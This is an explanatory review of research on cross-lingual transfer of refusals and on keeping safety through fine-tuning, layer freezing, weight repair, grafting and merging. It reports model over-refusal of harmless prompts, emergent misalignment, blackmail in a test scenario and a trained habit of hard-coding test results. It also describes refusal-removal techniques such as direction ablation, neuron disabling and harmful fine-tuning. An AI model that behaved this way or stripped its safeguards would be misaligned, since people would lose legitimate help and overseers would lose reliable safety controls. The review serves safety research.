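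### Adding chat behaviour to a language model

Older methods add weight differences instead of swapping layers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, took Meta's Llama 2 base model, trained it further on Traditional Chinese text, and then added everything that distinguished Meta's chat version from the base:

new model = Chinese model + (chat model − base model)

The bracketed difference is the chat vector. It covers the whole model and combines conversational ability with Meta's safety training, so the method doesn't show which layers matter.

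They tested the chat vector on 1,400 Chinese safety prompts, 200 from each of seven categories. After fine-tuning on Chinese instructions without the chat vector, their 13-billion-weight model gave unsafe answers to 21.4% of the prompts. The rate was 6.1% with the chat vector instead of that fine-tuning, and 3.4% with both. Training Meta's chat model on Chinese gave 7.9%. Adding the chat vector after the language training therefore worked better than training the chat model on Chinese, although the gap between 6.1% and 7.9% is small.

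Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, taught Llama 3.1 8B Galician, Swahili or Urdu using a method they call LayRA, which trains small sets of added weights in the first ten and last two layers, along with the embeddings and output matrix. They then added the resulting weight difference, scaled by 0.7, to Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model. At full strength, the result would equal the chat vector sum, because the order of addition doesn't matter. At 0.7, the model keeps all of Meta's instruction and safety training but receives a weaker form of the new language.

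The 20 layers in between are unchanged from the instruction-tuned model. Refusals would survive if they depended only on those layers and the layers received the same input, but the first ten layers now produce a different input. Owodunni and Kumar tested the instruction-tuned versions on inference between sentences, mathematics and general knowledge. None of these tests measures safety, so LayRA's effect on refusals is unknown.

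In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) proposed ElChat, a method that needs no base model. They added vocabulary for the new language to a chat model and trained the embeddings, the output matrix, and the bottom two and top two layers on ordinary text. They then merged each layer with its counterpart in the original chat model, which affected only the four trained layers because the others had not changed. Finally, they restored the original embeddings of the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

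ElChat was tested for safety in seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. The tests were TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which compare the probabilities a model assigns to benign and hateful sentences. ElChat beat the original chat model on all three, by up to 20 points. It also beat the chat vector on TruthfulQA, by 13 points with Llama 3.1, but the chat vector often did better on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate.

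None of these tests includes requests that a model should refuse, so ElChat's results do not show whether a Telugu speaker would get more refusals or fewer. On ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, the original safety-trained chat model scored lowest, below even the version trained only on ordinary text in the new language, without the merge or the restored markers. The tests therefore probably reflect how well a model understands the language at least as much as how it tends to behave.

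### One refusal direction in many languages

Why would safety training in English affect answers in Korean at all? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for an answer in the running state. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. For each language, they averaged a model's internal state over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result is a direction r in the running state, which they selected by how much refusal declined when they removed it. For r of length 1, they removed it from a state x at every layer by calculating

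x′ = x − (r · x) r

or strengthened refusal by adding a multiple of r at one layer.

Removing the English direction made the models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. Removing those from German, Chinese and Thai also worked, raising compliance to about 90% or more in most languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel. These results suggest that the models use much the same refusal signal across languages, which would explain how layers trained on English refusals can work on a Korean request.

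Yoruba is the exception. Without intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 1.9% in English and 29.2% in Korean. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction cut compliance in Yoruba from about 58% to 28%, but it was much less effective than in other languages.

Gemma still complied with more than a quarter of the Yoruba requests after the direction was added. The lower layers may not recognise a Yoruba request as harmful, leaving too little signal to trigger refusal, but this alone would not explain the remaining compliance, because adding the direction supplies that signal directly. The addition may have been too small for states that started far from refusal, or Gemma may not know enough Yoruba to phrase a refusal that the judge would recognise. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the judge saw only machine translations back into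 English.

In a related explanation, Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals are weak outside English because the models separate harmful and harmless prompts less clearly in other languages. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when prompts lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. The German result does not fit the explanation, because Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful German requests even though it separated German prompts less clearly than Yoruba ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Yoruba's score is higher than Llama's safety in that language would suggest. Poor separation may contribute to the failures, but the silhouette score does not predict in which languages they occur.

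### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang and colleagues looked for the shared mechanism in the weights. They defined a neuron as a single row or column of an attention matrix and excluded the MLPs. For each language, they took the neurons with the largest effect on the model's output for jailbreak prompts and discarded those that also ranked highly for harmless prompts. Disabling the remaining neurons in Llama raised the success rate of harmful prompts on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 67.0%, while disabling the same number of random neurons raised it only to 31.5%.

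Some of these neurons are in both the English set and another language's set. When Zhang and colleagues disabled only the shared ones, the success rate outside English rose from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama and from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3 8B. Disabling random neurons again had almost no effect. Refusal in these languages therefore depends partly on weights that also matter for refusal in English.

Zhang and colleagues go further and claim that languages other than English rely strictly on the shared neurons for their defence. Their figures do not support this. In Llama, disabling a language's full set raised the success rate by 37 points, averaged over all the languages tested, while disabling only the shared subset raised it by 6 points. The subset is smaller, so each shared neuron might still matter more than the others, but much of the effect comes from neurons outside it.

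They then trained only the English safety neurons on English refusals and their translations. The attack success rate against Llama on MultiJail fell from 31.5% to 2.2%, much lower than with English data alone. Training the same number of random neurons on the translated data lowered it to 13.1%, so the choice of neurons helped, but much of the improvement came from using data in several languages. Safety training in several languages can evidently also make a model safer in a language that it leaves out. When they left Bengali out of the training data, success rates in Bengali still fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other.

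This suggests using a safety expert trained on several languages as the donor for layer swapping. Shin and Hwang used only English safety data. A multilingual donor might have produced a useful hybrid in Swahili, where the Qwen safety expert had nothing to transfer, but nobody has reported testing this.

### Refusals in English and refusals of harmless requests

A hybrid might refuse a Chinese request in English. The best evidence comes from work on the chat vector by Huang and colleagues, who ran a language detector on the answers of a second model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B. They found that adding the chat vector often made the model answer in English. The table also gives the unsafe rate, averaged over the seven categories.

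| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Unsafe answers (%) | Safety prompts answered in Chinese (%) | Ordinary prompts answered in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat vector | 0.7 | 20.9 | 65.0 |
| Half chat vector | 16.2 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Chinese fine-tuning | 1.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese fine-tuning, full chat vector | 0.6 | 48.1 | 66.3 |
| Chinese fine-tuning, half chat vector | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |

With the full chat vector, the model switched language far more often on safety prompts than on ordinary ones. English refusals would explain this, since Meta's safety training was largely in English and the safety prompts are the ones that call for refusal. But Huang and colleagues did not count how many of the English answers were refusals, and the two sets of prompts differ in other ways. Halving the chat vector fixed the language switching in both versions, but in the version without Chinese fine-tuning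 it also brought back many unsafe answers.

Shin and Hwang's four printed examples are all in the target language, but they don't report how many of their hybrids' answers were in each language. An English refusal would count as safe in their results, although many Telugu speakers could not read it. They also report no test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Huang and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues, and Owodunni and Kumar report no rate of over-refusal in the target language either, so none of these papers measures whether its method carries English over-refusal into another language.

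*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures how often instruction-tuned models refuse harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, in several languages. A Llama model wrongly refused 6.4% of these prompts in English, 20.8% in Bengali and 25.0% in Amharic. Apertus refused more often in English (20.8%) than in Bengali (5.2%). A low rate in English is therefore a poor guide to the rate in other languages, and a hybrid needs testing in the language its users speak. After safety training in many languages, the Llama model's rate in Bengali fell to 1.1%, so making a model safer in more languages doesn't have to increase mistaken refusals. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which trains weights that matter for safety across languages, also reports that its method does not make models overly cautious.

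Even a perfect measurement of transfer would not settle which requests a model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues warn that using English as the anchor could impose English-speaking norms on other cultures. A benchmark translated from English prompts would not reveal this, because it contains the same norms as the training data.

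## Freezing or restoring layers to keep refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. This happened when Shin and Hwang trained Llama on ordinary Korean instructions. If refusals depend on particular layers, a developer might keep them by freezing those layers. Freezing avoids some of the problems of transplanting layers because the frozen layers stay in the model they were trained in, but the layers around them still change.

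### Finding a middle band

Li, Yao and colleagues tested this idea in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) on four chat models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3 mini. They put every request into the same template, so all prompts ended with the same characters. The running state at the last position therefore starts out identical for every request and diverges only as the layers bring in information from earlier in the prompt.

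At each layer, they compared the states of random pairs of requests, 500 pairs of each kind, and calculated

gap = average of [angle(harmless, harmful) − angle(harmless, another harmless)]

The gap was almost zero in the first few layers, widened in the middle of the network and then levelled off. The layers where it widened gave a rough location for what Li and colleagues call safety layers.

To find the exact boundaries of the band, the researchers multiplied all the weights in a range of layers by a constant close to 1, such as 1.2, and counted how many of 721 harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model refused. They used harmless requests because the models already refused nearly all the harmful ones. Llama 2 refused 169 of the harmless requests before scaling, 187 with layers 9 to 12 scaled up, and 237 with layers 9 to 14 scaled up. Adding layer 15 lowered the count to 218. Scaling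 layers 6 to 14 raised it to 297, but adding layer 5 cut it to 189. The researchers therefore placed the band at layers 6 to 14, counting from zero.

This procedure finds layers that make a model refuse more when amplified. Those may not be the layers that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a layer that made refusal more likely for every request would also raise the refusal count. In both Llama models, the band does include layers 8 to 11, the block that did best in Zong and colleagues' transplants.

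Li and colleagues also copied the top half of Llama 3 8B Instruct into the pretrained base model and gave the hybrid 100 harmful questions. GPT-4o rated the quality of its answers at 3.19 out of 5, compared with 1.88 for the base model, but the hybrid showed no tendency to refuse. The higher layers carried over fluency but not refusals, broadly in line with Zong and colleagues' results for their Llama pair.

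### Freezing the band during ordinary training

In the main test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ordinary examples with different layers frozen. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model then answered.

| Model and safety layers | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | All lower layers frozen | All higher layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
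| Llama 3 8B, 6–12 | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, 6–14 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 2B, 6–11 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Phi-3 mini, 11–15 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 |

Freezing the band prevented most of the damage to refusals. The number of frozen layers doesn't explain this, since freezing 7 middle layers in Llama 3 protected refusals far better than freezing the 19 layers above them. Freezing only the layers below the band made three of the four models more compliant than freezing nothing did.

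Li and colleagues also used two altered datasets that contained no harmful requests but pushed the models towards compliance. One contained a backdoor, a trigger phrase meant to switch on the altered behaviour. After training on the backdoor data, the models answered an average of 60.5% of the harmful requests with nothing frozen and 7.0% with the safety layers frozen. The researchers did not test freezing other layers on this data. On the other altered dataset, the averages were 5.6% with the safety layers frozen, 65.0% with the lower layers frozen and 46.8% with the higher layers frozen. In all these experiments, freezing the safety layers had little effect on how well the models learned the new task.

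Freezing layers protected refusals less when the training data included harmful examples. Li and colleagues mixed 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary ones. With its safety layers frozen, Llama 2 answered 7.9%, 25.6% and 68.3% of harmful requests, compared with 26.0%, 53.7% and 93.5% with nothing frozen. Phi-3 answered 78.8% after training with 200 harmful examples, even with its safety layers frozen.

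### A retest with harmful data

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 examples, all harmful, and looked for the depth at which refusal could be recovered.

To find this depth, they used activation patching, replacing the fine-tuned model's whole state at one layer with the original model's, for both the prompt and every token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts, but layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%. Using the original model's state from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the patch did not work merely by disturbing the model.

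They then repeated the training but froze every layer from the bottom of the network up to about the recovery depth. The table shows the results for 100 harmful examples. Each range covers three training runs. The safety classifier Llama Guard labelled which answers were unsafe.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal rate before (%) | Refusal rate after, layers frozen (%) | Unsafe rate after, nothing frozen (%) | Unsafe rate after, layers frozen (%) |
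|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 (of 32) | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 (of 32) | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 (of 32) | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 (of 40) | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–31 (of 48) | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 (of 48) | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 |

Refusal almost disappeared in all six models, even in Yi, where 40 of the 48 layers were frozen. Lee and colleagues also froze the bands of layers that Li and colleagues had published, in the same four models. Refusal fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%, and freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in the model gave similar results.

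With fewer harmful examples, freezing did help. After training on five examples, Llama refused at most 5% of harmful prompts with nothing frozen and 91% to 96% with layers 0 to 17 frozen. With the same number of top layers frozen instead, it refused only 16% to 24%, so position mattered, as it had in the 2024 study. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo 2 7B kept nearly all its refusals after 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept roughly a fifth to three fifths. In Yi, freezing the top layers protected refusals almost as well as freezing the lower ones, so that test provides little evidence about which layers matter. Training on five or ten examples did not remove refusal in OLMo 2 13B even with nothing frozen.

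A developer is more likely to encounter a few harmful examples hidden in useful data than an entirely harmful dataset. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama on 100 examples, 5% of them harmful. With its lower layers frozen, the model kept a refusal rate of 74% to 92% and still learned the intended task. The refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14% when 15% of the examples were harmful, and to at most 4% when 35% were. So freezing could protect a customer whose data accidentally contain a little harmful material, but it offers little protection against someone who can choose how much to include.

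### How higher layers undo a frozen signal

In the invented two-layer donor from the start of the report, the upper layer multiplied the lower layer's harm signal of 1 by 4, which put the score above the refusal threshold of 2. If a developer freezes the lower layer, further training can still reduce the multiplier to 1. The score then drops to 1 and the model complies, even though the harm signal is unchanged. In a real transformer, the higher layers could also cancel the signal by adding something to the running state.

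The patching result is compatible with this. When no layers were frozen, training changed Llama's higher layers too, yet restoring the original state at layer 15 brought refusal back, so the changes to the higher layers were not enough to remove refusal by themselves. But that finding covers only the changes from one training run in which every layer could be trained. When the lower layers were frozen, the same harmful data produced different changes in the weight matrices that could still be trained, and the average change per matrix was larger.

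Patching the newly trained models supports this explanation. After Llama was trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen, inserting the original model's state at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer restored refusal. The recovery depth had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. In the other five models, the new recovery depth was two to nine layers above the frozen layers. Lee and colleagues also patched in the opposite direction, inserting states from the Llama model trained with frozen layers into the original. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced refusal from at least 93% to zero, while states from a model trained on harmless data left it at 70% to 85%.

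Freezing only Llama's lower layers, 0 to 5, left the recovery depth at layer 15. The damage moved upwards only when the frozen layers covered those where it would otherwise have occurred, so it doesn't just move to the first trainable layer.

Freezing a middle band also leaves the lowest layers free to change. When training could alter only the bottom four layers, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models, with unsafe rates of at least 50%. Results varied more when only the last layer was trainable. Refusal fell to 13% or less in four models, but remained at 66% to 73% in OLMo 2 7B and 90% to 96% in OLMo 2 13B. Therefore, even if refusal can be recovered at a particular layer after one kind of training, other training could still remove it by changing different layers.

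### Few refusals, fewer unsafe answers

In the retest, OLMo 2 13B lost nearly all its refusals, but freezing reduced its unsafe rate from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Lee and colleagues detected refusals by searching the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot", and many answers that gave no harmful help contained no such phrase.

Across all their experiments, 91,090 answers to harmful prompts had both a refusal score and a Llama Guard rating. If every refusal counts as safe and every other answer as unsafe, the two measures disagreed on 9,653 answers (10.6%). Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they matched no refusal phrase, and rated the other 736 unsafe although they did match one.

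Freezing made such disagreements more common. Across the six models, answers that Llama Guard rated safe despite having no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30% of the total. About two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. One model, for example, repeated a request for a program to steal company data and added that this was illegal and unethical, but offered no code. A person might well count that answer as a refusal. The refusal rate therefore understates what freezing preserved, although most frozen models still gave unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts.

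### Base models already separate harmful requests

Li and colleagues found no gap between harmful and harmless requests in three pretrained base models. They concluded that base models cannot distinguish the two and that safety training creates the layers that do. Lee and colleagues tested this more directly with a linear probe, a classifier that scores each prompt using a weighted sum of the numbers in the running state. They trained separate probes on three base models and on the chat models made from them, using the same prompts and template.

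The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. A classifier that used only the words of the prompts scored at most 0.846, so the base models' states contained information beyond the presence of suspicious words.

Averaging the angles, as the 2024 study did, could easily have hidden this. If every state has length 1 and harmful requests add a component of 0.1 in a direction where harmless requests have none, the cosine between a harmful and a harmless state falls by only 0.5%, which would hardly show on a graph. A probe that reads that one direction could still separate all the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

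Similar probes could also separate harmful from harmless prompts after harmful fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on each original chat model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned version. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, and it was higher than the words-only classifier's in 67 of 72 tests. But the scores of harmful and harmless prompts had often shifted together, so the probe's old cut-off no longer fell between them. In 49 of the tests, it classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly.

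The base model could probably separate harmful requests from harmless ones nearly as well as a safety-trained model, so finding that a hybrid or fine-tuned model still separates them is weak evidence that its safety training survived. Safety training must mainly change how the model acts on the difference, which a probe does not measure.

### Why both freezing results can hold

The two studies used different training data. None of the examples in Li and colleagues' main tests rewarded a model for answering a harmful request. Refusals weakened as a side effect of learning something else, and freezing the middle layers could prevent this. Training on harmful examples directly rewards answering harmful requests, so it keeps changing the unfrozen layers until the model complies.

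The 2024 results for harmful mixtures fit this explanation, since the protection weakened steadily as the harmful share grew. But other factors besides the number of harmful examples also matter. Llama 2 with its safety layers frozen answered only a quarter of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones, whereas Llama 3.1 lost most of its refusals after training on 15 harmful examples in a set of 100. The two experiments used different models, proportions of harmful examples and training settings.

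Lee and colleagues found that the published bands fail against directly harmful data. They did not repeat the original tests on ordinary and backdoor data, so their results do not establish how reliable the bands are for the harmless fine-tuning that most developers do.

### Protecting directions instead of layers

If higher layers can learn to disregard a frozen signal, another approach is to protect the signal at several depths. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave all the original weights frozen and train small modules that edit the running state at chosen layers. At each of these layers, they first identify a set of directions associated with refusal. During training, they penalise

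‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where h is the state before the edit, h′ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The modules can still make other changes to learn a task.

After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% to 99% of harmful prompts with this method, compared with 25% to 31% after ordinary LoRA training. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 67% instead of 76%. The same table lists 21% to 33% under "%H5", apparently the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score, which is hard to reconcile with such a high refusal rate. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, freezing layers also still worked on this model after ten examples, so a comparison at 100 examples would show more clearly whether protecting directions works better.

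### Restoring drifted weights with SafeMERGE

A developer can also let fine-tuning change the model freely and repair it afterwards. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) trains two sets of LoRA changes for a chat model, one on the intended task and one on harmful requests with safe answers. It then blends the two only where a test suggests that task training has moved the model away from safe behaviour.

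For each weight matrix, let V be the difference between the chat model's weights and the base model's. D is the change made by the task training, and S is the change made by the safety training. The method calculates

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

ρ = cos(D, CD)

Multiplying by C emphasises the part of D that lies along the directions in which chat training changed the matrix most. If ρ is below a threshold τ, the method replaces D with

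αD + (1 − α)S

where α is the weight given to the task training. Otherwise it keeps D as it is.

Suppose that chat training changed a matrix's output in only one direction. A task change entirely along that direction has a ρ of 1. If the task change also has an equally large part in an unrelated direction, ρ is 0.71, and if that part is twice as large, ρ is 0.45. With a threshold of 0.75, which worked best for Llama 3.1, the method would apply blending in the last two cases.

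A change that exactly reversed the chat training would also have a ρ of 1, because changing the sign of D also changes the sign of CD and leaves the cosine the same. So although the rule detects changes in unrelated directions, it cannot distinguish strengthening the chat training from undoing it. Like the chat vector, V also includes much that may have nothing to do with safety.

Djuhera and colleagues tested four chat models. The table shows results after training on GSM8K. The unsafe rate is the share of responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard judged unsafe.

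| Model | Unsafe: original (%) | Unsafe: fine-tuned (%) | Unsafe: SafeMERGE (%) | GSM8K: original (%) | GSM8K: fine-tuned (%) | GSM8K: SafeMERGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

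The blended models kept the improvement in mathematics and lost most of the increase in unsafe answers. Three of them became safer than the original chat model, so the method restored old refusals and also added some of the effect of the new safety training, which by itself had reduced the unsafe rates to 1.3–6.8%. After training on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, blending lowered the unsafe rates from 12.5–26.0% to 8.1–11.1% and changed task accuracy by less than one point.

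Mixing safety examples into the task data is a simpler alternative. With 2,500 safety examples, it gave unsafe rates of 7.5% to 13.7% after the mathematics training, which matched SafeMERGE on Llama 2 and were worse on the other three models. The comparison may favour SafeMERGE somewhat, because Djuhera and colleagues appear to have tuned τ and α on the same benchmarks they used to report results.

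The "layers" that the method blends are individual attention matrices. LoRA training changed two of these matrices in each transformer layer and did not change the MLPs. The method blended 28 or 29 of the 64 changed matrices in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. It therefore repaired only changes in attention weights, and the results don't show how it would handle a model whose MLPs had also changed.

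One test of the cosine rule selected matrices by Euclidean distance instead, which depends on how far the weights moved as well as on the direction. On Llama 3.1, the resulting model had an unsafe rate of 17.4% and solved 42.1% of the mathematics problems, far below the original model's 73.8%. The procedure therefore seems to have damaged the model in some way beyond choosing the wrong matrices to repair. Blending the same number of randomly chosen matrices would be a cleaner comparison.

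### Limits of repair after harmful training

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless tasks and did not test jailbreaks. Their main results also don't include a measure of over-refusal, so a blended model might give fewer unsafe answers partly by refusing harmless requests more often.

The retest included a repair that uses the same kind of cosine test. Where ρ is below the threshold, it replaces the change D with a scaled CD instead of blending in safety weights. On Llama 3.1 after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, a threshold of 0.7 restored refusal to between 52% and 80% in one setting and to between 6% and 12% in another. Replacing every change restored it to between 80% and 96%. A threshold chosen for harmless fine-tuning could therefore leave much of the damage from harmful data in place, although blending in new safety weights might do better.

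Lee and colleagues also tested whether the directions taken from chat training mattered, by shrinking each change to the same size without altering its direction. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, shrinking alone restored only 28% to 78% of refusals, so the directions helped. After two kinds of fine-tuning designed to defeat repairs, shrinking alone worked just as well as using the directions, and both methods restored more than 90% of refusals.

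How well a repair works can depend heavily on the training that came before it. A different repair, which removes the two largest components of each weight change, restored refusal to at least 76% in four models after short fine-tuning. On Llama, it recovered only about a third of the original refusals after longer training that changed more of the weights, and none after training designed to evade it. SafeMERGE has passed its tests on harmless tasks, but it would need similar tests on harmful data before a developer could rely on it there.

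## Merging and grafting misaligned models

SafeMERGE repairs a fine-tuned model by blending in a weight difference learned from safe answers. The same arithmetic works with a weight difference learned from harmful data, so a model could pick up bad behaviour without being trained on harmful examples. Researchers have tested this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful data from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

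### A graft as an equation

A graft takes what training did to one model and adds it to another, as the chat vector did with chat training:

new weights = recipient's weights + α × (donor's weights after training − donor's weights before training)

The number α is the strength of the graft. Suppose training on bad advice moves a weight in a base model from 0.50 to 0.53, a difference of 0.03, and the same weight is 0.58 in the chat version of the model. A graft at strength 1 changes the chat model's weight to 0.61, and a graft at strength 3 changes it to 0.67. The same calculation applies to every other weight, using that weight's own difference.

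Training the chat version directly on the bad advice would also start with the weight at 0.58 but might end with it at 0.56, because the best change to one weight depends on all the others. Grafting therefore relies on the assumption that a change learned in the base model has much the same effect in the chat version.

### Grafting bad advice

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical advice and, in a separate run, on conversations containing risky financial advice. The base model has no conversation format, so they used the format of the post-trained version, which Qwen's developers had trained to act as an assistant. They then added the LoRA weight difference from each run to the post-trained version. For comparison, they also trained the post-trained version directly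 on the same conversations.

Each model answered eight harmless questions 100 times each. With three training runs per condition, this gave about 2,400 answers per condition. GPT-4o scored every answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold kept gibberish out of the count.

| Training data | Trained directly: misaligned (%) | Graft at strength 1: misaligned (%) | Stronger graft: misaligned (%) |
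|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 15.0 | 0.13 | 15.8 (strength 3) |
| Risky financial advice | 17.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 (strength 2.5) |

At the strength the difference was learned at, the graft had almost no effect (0.13%, or about three answers in 2,400). At two and a half to three times that strength, it matched direct training on the medical data and came fairly close on the financial data. The grafted models were still at least 87% coherent at both peaks. Increasing the strength of the directly trained change did more damage. With the medical data, coherence had already fallen below 80% at strength 1.25.

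Nutter and colleagues attribute the need for extra strength to the mismatch between the model that learned the change and the model that received it. They argue that too little training isn't the cause, because one measure of the change's size was slightly larger for the graft than for direct training (1.66 against 1.57 on the financial data). Training the donor for three epochs instead of one raised the graft's figure to 2.39, and the graft still produced no misaligned answers at strength 1. But that increase was only 44%, and the financial graft needed a factor of 2.5, so the longer run doesn't rule out that a bigger change of the same kind would have worked.

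They also conclude that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on post-training, since a base model can learn it. That seems right about learning, but the misaligned answers all came from a post-trained model with the graft added, so the experiment doesn't show how much post-training contributes to expressing what the base model learned.

The low rate at strength 1 is only partly reassuring for anyone checking a graft for safety, because the same weight difference held a tendency that a test at one strength would have missed.

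### Grafts learned from documents

The mismatch appeared only with conversational training data. Most of Nutter and colleagues' grafts came from training on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and evaluation reports, that described an AI model with a particular habit. The four habits were concern for animal welfare, optimism in certain contexts, self-promotion, and hard-coding a program's expected test results instead of solving the problem.

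These grafts worked at strength 1. A judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each model showed its habit. Averaged over the four habits, the unmodified Qwen3-14B scored 24.5, the grafted version 53.6 and the directly trained version 60.9, so the graft carried over about 80% of the effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 27.2, 42.5 and 74.6, so the graft carried over about a third.

The grafted models had fewer side effects. After direct training, Qwen gave a 53% chance that Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, really exists, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% before either. Nutter and colleagues caution that stronger expression of a habit often comes with more damage, so researchers should compare the methods at equal levels of expression. They did this in a related experiment on false facts, and grafting still caused much less damage than direct training.

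Grafting can also transfer good behaviour. Nutter and colleagues used released versions of Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion weights. Before post-training, some versions had trained on documents setting out principles for an AI's conduct. In a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail, the version with this training did so in 31.5% of trials after supervised fine-tuning, not much below the 37% of a control version without it. When the researchers instead added the weight difference produced by the documents to the fine-tuned control model, the rate fell to 1.2%. After reinforcement learning, a later stage of post-training, the rates were 32.5% for the trained version, 45% for the control and 0.2% for the graft.

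Much of the graft's advantage probably comes from timing. Post-training had weakened the principles in the version that learned them early, whereas Nutter and colleagues did not train the grafted model further. Further training might weaken a graft in the same way, whether it carries good or bad behaviour.

### Merging with a less safe model

A person merging several finished models may know little about how safe each one is. A 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", was an early warning that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. Later papers sometimes cite it for a different and stronger claim, that merging makes individually safe models unsafe.

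Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, measured how much the outcome depends on how the models are merged. For Llama 3 8B, they combined an instruction-tuned model and a safety-trained model with task experts and recorded the share of toxic answers.

| Llama 3 8B | Toxic answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4 |
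| Safety-trained model | 6.1 |
| Task expert 1 | 25.8 |
| Task expert 2 | 24.1 |
| Plain average of weights | 22.7 |
| TIES merge | 17.6 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 |

The mean of the four parents' rates is 18.6%, so plain weight averaging gave a result closer to the task experts than to the safety-trained model. The merged model was still slightly less toxic than either expert. TIES, which discards the smallest weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down, brought the rate to just below the parents' mean.

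Roy and colleagues' own method, AlignMerge, searches for weights close to those of all the parents, but penalises movement in the directions that most affect answers to safety prompts. A second penalty applies when the model's internal states no longer separate safe from unsafe answers clearly enough. The toxicity rate was 14.7% without the first penalty and 13.9% without the second. The full method was almost as useful as the task experts.

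The method's lead over rivals such as SafeMERGE is less certain. Roy and colleagues say SafeMERGE replaces a task change with a safety change wherever the two point in different directions, but the published method compares the task change with the earlier chat training and then blends the task and safety changes. If they tested the version they describe, the 11.8% they report for it is weak evidence of how the original would perform. Toxicity is also a different measure from refusal.

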